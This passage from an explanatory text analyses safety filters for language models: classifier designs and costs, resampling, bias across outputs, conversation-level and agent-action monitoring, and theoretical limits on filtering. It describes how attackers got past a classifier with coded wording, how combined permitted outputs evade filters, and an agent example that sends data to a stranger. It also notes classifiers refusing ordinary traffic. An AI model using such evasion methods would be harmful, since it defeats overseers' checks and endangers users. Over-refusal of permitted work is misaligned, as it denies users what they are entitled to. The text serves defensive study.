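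According to *Exstill* (2026), a paper on processor design that summarises such systems, the classifiers reduced the success rate of 10,000 artificial attacks from 86% to 4.4%. They also raised the share of ordinary traffic that Claude refused by 0.38 percentage points and required 23.7% more computation. Sharma and colleagues also report more than 3,000 hours of attacks by people, none of whom found a method that worked on all ten test questions. But those people attacked an earlier version that refused far more requests, so their results and the low refusal rate come from different filters. Anthropic's *next generation constitutional classifiers*, a later summary, mentions a bug bounty that turned up one method that worked across many questions.

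#### The successor

*Constitutional Classifiers++* (Cunningham, Wei and colleagues, 2026) describes how attackers defeated the first design by telling the model to write in code, for example by calling dangerous chemicals "food flavorings". A classifier that received only the output could not detect the coded meaning. Its replacement, an exchange classifier, evaluates the output together with the prompt. For the same reason, both models in a conditional classifier should receive the user's prompt along with the candidate they score.

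The exchange classifier took more computation, so the researchers added a lightweight first stage that checks every exchange and passes only suspicious ones to a classifier that needs more computation. In the final version, the first stage is a linear probe, a simple calculation on the internal activations that the generator has already produced.

| System | Computation, relative to the first design | Serious failures found per million attempts | Share of traffic refused |
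|---|---|---|---|
| Separate input and output classifiers | 100% | 18.7 | 0.073% |
| Exchange classifier | 150% | 8.9 | 0.038% |
| Two-stage version | 27.8% | 8.8 | 0.036% |
| Final version with probe | 3.5% | 5.1 | 0.050% |

The failure rates are based on 13, 2, 5 and 1 serious failures, too few to rank the last three systems. The savings in computation are much clearer. *Exstill* reports Anthropic's estimate that the remaining overhead is about 1% on one of Anthropic's models.

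Cunningham and colleagues measured the 0.05% refusal rate in a month-long trial of the final version on real traffic. That rate covers every exchange the classifiers flagged, including any harmful ones, so the rate of false refusals is at most 0.05%.

A resampling filter could use a similar first stage. If a probe sent only 10% of candidates to a scoring model as large as the generator, the computation at a 2% base rate would fall from 2.1 to about 1.2 times that of unfiltered generation. But the loop would accept any unwanted candidate that the probe missed.

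According to *Exstill*, OpenAI also runs small, fast classifiers first, then checks only what they select with a slower model that reasons about OpenAI's safety policies. Sometimes the slower check runs separately so that it doesn't delay the reply. A resampling loop can't do this, because it must score a candidate before returning it.

#### Blocking compared with resampling

At these refusal rates, resampling would take little extra computation. Drawing ten more candidates for each of the 0.05% of exchanges that the final version flagged would increase total generation by about 0.5%.

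A better reason to block is that resampling gives an attacker more chances. Suppose an attacker finds a prompt to which nearly every answer is harmful, and the classifier misses 5% of those answers. A system that blocks at the first rejection lets a harmful answer through 5% of the time, while one that draws up to four answers does so 19% of the time, even if it refuses when all four are rejected. An attacker can also resend the prompt to a blocking system, but each attempt leaves a record that the company can use to close the account. A developer could resample when the input looks ordinary and block at the first rejection when it looks like an attack.

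## Behaviour that a single output does not reveal

A filter could judge every candidate correctly and still let some failures through, because some failures are visible only across a set of outputs, over a conversation or in the effects of an action.

### Biases across many outputs

A model that makes every doctor in its stories a man is biased, but no single story reveals the bias, because a story about a male doctor is unobjectionable on its own.

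Chen, Zhan and colleagues (2025), in *More Women, Same Stereotypes*, asked ten chat models to open a story about someone in a given occupation, collecting 75 stories from each model for each of 106 occupations. Women were typically 65% to just over 80% of the main characters. GPT-2 XL, a base model, made the main character a man in 82% of its stories. The researchers suspect that assistant training caused the difference, though GPT-2 XL is also much older than the chat models. The chat models' ranking of occupations from most female to most male still matched human stereotypes better than it matched the US workforce.

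In the stories that Menz, Kuderer and colleagues (2024) collected for *Gender Representation of Health Care Professionals in Large Language Model–Generated Stories*, almost every nurse was "she". In *Evaluating the Presence of Sex Bias in Clinical Reasoning* (2026), four chat models labelled every cardiology case male and every psychiatry case female. In *Once Upon a Bias*, Muthukumarana, Godaliyadda and colleagues (2026) compared 62,873 bedtime stories from 16 models and found that stories for sons put more weight on agency, and less on communion (warmth and closeness to others), than stories for daughters. That bias appears only when someone compares outputs to the two prompts, so even a thousand outputs to one prompt would not reveal it.

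None of these studies filtered the outputs, but the effect of a resampling loop is easy to work out. The loop preserves the relative odds of accepted texts, so if every story passes, the share of men stays at 82%. Conditioning on "stereotyped stories" doesn't help. Suppose the conditioned model makes every doctor a man and otherwise matches the base model. Each story about a man then has a ratio of 1/0.82, or 1.22, and each story about a woman has a ratio of zero. A threshold above 1.22 leaves the share of men at 82%, while a lower one reduces it to zero by rejecting every story about a man.

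#### Accepting at random to correct the balance

The best reply is to replace the threshold with a probability of acceptance that depends on the protagonist's gender. If the program accepts every story about a woman and 22% of those about men (18/82), half of the accepted stories will be about women. It accepts 36% of candidates, so each accepted story takes 2.8 draws on average. In *A Distributional Approach to Controlled Text Generation* (2020), Khalifa, Elsahar and Dymetman proved a general result which implies that no other distribution with an even split is closer to the base model than this one. They then trained a model to approximate such a target. The share of its biographies that were about women rose from 7.4% to about 36%, well short of the intended 50%.

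In *Sampling from Discrete Energy-Based Models with Quality/Efficiency Trade-offs*, Eikema, Kruszewski and colleagues (2021) got closer by adding random acceptance to a model trained in this way. They wanted only biographies of scientists, half of them women, and identified women by counting pronouns. When the program accepted one candidate in ten, 44.8% of the biographies were about women. When it accepted one in 1,000, 49.5% were. The original model wrote a female scientist's biography 0.14% of the time. Accepting all of those and an equal number of other scientists' biographies would give exactly half women while accepting about one candidate in 360, so the trained model saves computation only if a slight imbalance is acceptable.

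This reply requires a developer to know which attribute to balance and what share to aim for. For doctors, a developer could defend either an even split between men and women or the split in the actual workforce. The weights also have to vary with the prompt, since a user who asks for a story about a grandfather should get a man every time.

### A harmful whole made of harmless parts

Suppose an assistant recommends a drug over ten replies, each describing a study that found a benefit. Every description is accurate, but the assistant never mentions five other studies that found harm. A filter for deceit could correctly accept each reply, although the conversation as a whole misleads the user.

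Glukhov, Shumailov and colleagues argue in *LLM Censorship* (2023) that a user can misuse a model by combining permitted outputs into something the provider forbids, and that this limits any filter that judges outputs separately.

A filter can detect behaviour spread over several replies by scoring the whole conversation. The conversation's behaviour score is the sum of its replies' scores, provided that both models read everything said earlier. If each reply about the drug scores 0.3, a threshold of 1.6 accepts every reply on its own, but the running total passes 1.6 at the sixth. With an exact absence model as the reference, the earlier limit on false alarms from Ville's inequality holds for conversations of any length. For misuse, the total should also include the user's messages, because much of the evidence is in what the user asks for.

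Scoring whole conversations takes more computation than scoring single outputs. If the program rereads the whole conversation after each of ten equally long exchanges, it processes 55 exchanges' worth of text instead of ten. Saving the models' intermediate results avoids most of this rereading but takes memory. The conditioned model also has to predict how slow deception unfolds over many replies, and such deception is probably rarer in its training text than plain insults.

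Resampling also becomes less useful, because the loop can redraw only the latest reply. Suppose the user has already read five replies about the drug, with a total score of 1.5. A sixth reply that scores 0.2 would be acceptable in a new conversation, but here it raises the total above the threshold. The program may have to end the conversation or correct an earlier reply.

Scoring a whole conversation also misses anything that a user assembles across separate conversations. Glukhov and colleagues recommend treating misuse as a security problem, with access controls and monitoring of users. Monitoring requires keeping records of what each person asks, which reduces their privacy.

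### Actions that nobody can take back

An agent is a language model connected to tools, so that a program carries out some of its outputs. If the agent drafts an email, the program can reject the draft and sample another, but rejecting the draft after sending the email has no effect.

*Towards a Unified Misuse Monitoring Benchmark* (2026) defines two points in the record of an agent's work. The goal onset is the first message in which the agent commits to the harmful goal, and the execution onset is the first tool call at or after that message. In one of the paper's examples, the agent completes the harmful goal by sending an email at message 68. A filter that scores the record after that message can raise an alarm but can't prevent the harm.

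The program should therefore hold every action until the classifier has scored it. This adds little delay, because a tool call is usually short. At 50 tokens a second, a call of 50 tokens takes one second to write and less to score. The program can also sample several actions in parallel, as long as it executes only one.

Holding each of an agent's actions for checking is less effective than filtering whole outputs, because earlier actions stay in place while the program redraws the next one. The method is therefore a form of segment rejection and keeps bad openings. Suppose an agent copies a customer list into a shared folder, which is ordinary work, and then drafts an email that sends the folder to a stranger. Rejecting the email does not undo the copy, and the agent may draft a similar email at the next step. If it drafts ten such emails and the filter independently misses 5% of them,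 the chance that at least one goes out is about 40%. When an action could do serious damage, stopping the task at the first rejection is safer than redrawing.

An action's effects may also be hard to judge from its text. The same command to delete a file can be harmless or disastrous, depending on whether a backup exists. A developer can reduce this problem by first running the action on a copy of the data, or by giving the agent only tools whose effects are reversible.

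### Failures over many requests

With a base rate of 2% and error rates of 5%, the residual rate (the share of accepted outputs that show the behaviour) is 0.11%, or 0.107% before rounding. If failures are independent, the chance of at least one in n outputs is 1 − (1 − 0.00107)ⁿ:

| Accepted outputs | Expected failures | Chance of at least one |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 0.11 | 10% |
| 1,000 | 1.1 | 66% |
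| 10,000 | 11 | 99.998% |

One failure in about 930 outputs may be tolerable for rudeness, but probably not for an action that destroys data. Reducing the chance of any failure in 1,000 outputs to 1% would require a miss rate of about one in 2,100, with the false rejection rate still at 5%. To show with 95% confidence that a filter's miss rate is that low, a developer would need to test it on about 6,400 examples of the behaviour without a miss. Even Ziegler and colleagues' test, with 2,447 injuries, was too small to show this.

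Real failures cluster around certain users and prompts. Suppose 100 users each make 1,000 requests, and one user, whose prompts make the behaviour likely, gets all the failures. The average rate is still 0.107%, but that user sees about 107 failures and the other 99 see none. A user who looks for prompts that cause failures can also push their own failure rate far above the average.

Adding a second filter can reduce this risk. If it has the same error rates as the first and its mistakes are independent of the first filter's, the chance of a failure in 1,000 outputs falls from 66% to about 5.5%. If it misses half of the unwanted outputs that the first one misses, the chance is still 43%. Two filters built from the same model may miss the same outputs, so the second should use a different model or a different kind of evidence, such as a record of what an action changed.

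### What cryptography implies about filters

In each of these cases, someone who saw enough of the evidence could recognise the failure. Theorists have separately studied whether a filter can always recognise harm when it has the evidence and a realistic amount of computation.

Glukhov and colleagues gave an early argument that no filter can always judge correctly what generated code would do. By Rice's theorem, no procedure can decide correctly for every possible program whether it has a given non-trivial behaviour. They acknowledge that the theorem concerns idealised computers with unlimited memory, but point out that detecting malicious programs is also hard on real computers.

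Ball, Gluch and colleagues (2025), in *On the Impossibility of Separating Intelligence from Judgment*, prove limits that depend on computing power. Their main assumption is that time-lock puzzles exist. Someone can make such a puzzle quickly, but nobody else can solve it without a long series of steps. Each step depends on the one before, so extra processors don't shorten the series. Cryptographers have proposed several such puzzles, all based on unproven but widely studied conjectures.

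| Filter | Which filters fail | Assumption | What the model or the harm must be like |
|---|---|---|---|
| Input | Those much faster than the model | Time-lock puzzles | A specially built model |
| Input | All efficient ones | One-way functions, which are easy to compute but hard to reverse | The model shares a secret key with the attacker |
| Input | All efficient ones | Public-key encryption | The model has a public key that the attacker uses |
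| Output | All efficient ones, even those slower than the model | Time-lock puzzles | Harm that takes far longer to judge than the filter can run |

"Efficient" means that the running time grows no faster than some fixed power of the size of the problem.

#### Input filters

The main theorem shows that, for any sufficiently varied source of innocent prompts, there is a model and a source of prompts that make it produce harmful output, which no filter much faster than the model can tell from the innocent ones. The filter fails because it lacks the time to run a computation that the model can run.

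The theorem doesn't show that any deployed model has this weakness. In *Lecture 18*, their notes on a lecture by Gluch, Marinov and Fitzgerald (2026) stress that the proof builds a new malicious model around an honest one. Ball and colleagues reply that an outside body, such as a regulator, may have to filter models whose internals it cannot inspect. Its filter would have to work for every model, so one counterexample rules out a guarantee. The argument is weaker for a developer filtering a model it trained itself.

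#### Output filters

An output filter has more information than a prompt filter because it reads both the prompt and the answer. Ball and colleagues note that building an output filter is trivial if harm is easy to recognise in the answer. Their theorem concerns harm that is hard to judge, such as their example of a complicated business plan that cuts costs by subtly excluding certain clients.

An earlier version of *Computational Barriers to Filtering for AI Alignment* (Ball, Gluch and colleagues, 2026) proves that for every model there is another with a similar running time, and a measure of harm, such that no efficient filter can tell the second model's harmful outputs from the first model's harmless ones. This holds even if the filter uses more computation than the model. The measure represents an output's eventual effect on the world, which can take far longer to appear than any filter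 can run. The 2026 version concludes that the only way to judge some outputs is to carry them out. Holding an action until it has a score gives no protection against such outputs.

The later version also concludes that developers must spend at least as much on safety as on capability. That goes beyond the theorems, which concern worst cases. In easier cases, such as recognising most insults, a small classifier can be enough however large the generator is.

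#### Does scoring with the generator avoid these limits?

The main input theorem covers only filters that are much faster than the model. A conditional classifier that uses the generator's own network does about as much arithmetic per token as the generator, which largely removes the difference in computation, although scoring a finished text still takes far fewer successive steps than writing it. Scoring with a much smaller model saves computation but restores the difference. Hidden reasoning can also restore it, because if the generator reasons through thousands of tokens and the classifier reads only the final answer, the generator has done computation that the classifier hasn't.

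Ball and colleagues object that an equally powerful filter would also need aligning, and that if people could trust it, they could use it in place of the model. The second objection is weak for base models, because a base model can recognise insults and still write them, so the same network can be useful as a classifier without being safe as a generator. The first still applies, since someone has to check that the condition selects the intended behaviour. Marinov and Fitzgerald point out that the theorem does not rule out an equally powerful filter, but inputs designed to fool it might still succeed.

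Giving the filter as much computing power as the model does not avoid the output theorem, which also covers filters stronger than the model. If no efficient filter can distinguish harmful outputs from harmless ones, the behaviour score can't either, because it can be computed efficiently. Most failures, however, will occur because the network never learnt the relevant distinction. In the earlier village bridge example, running the same network again as a classifier would not supply the missing date.
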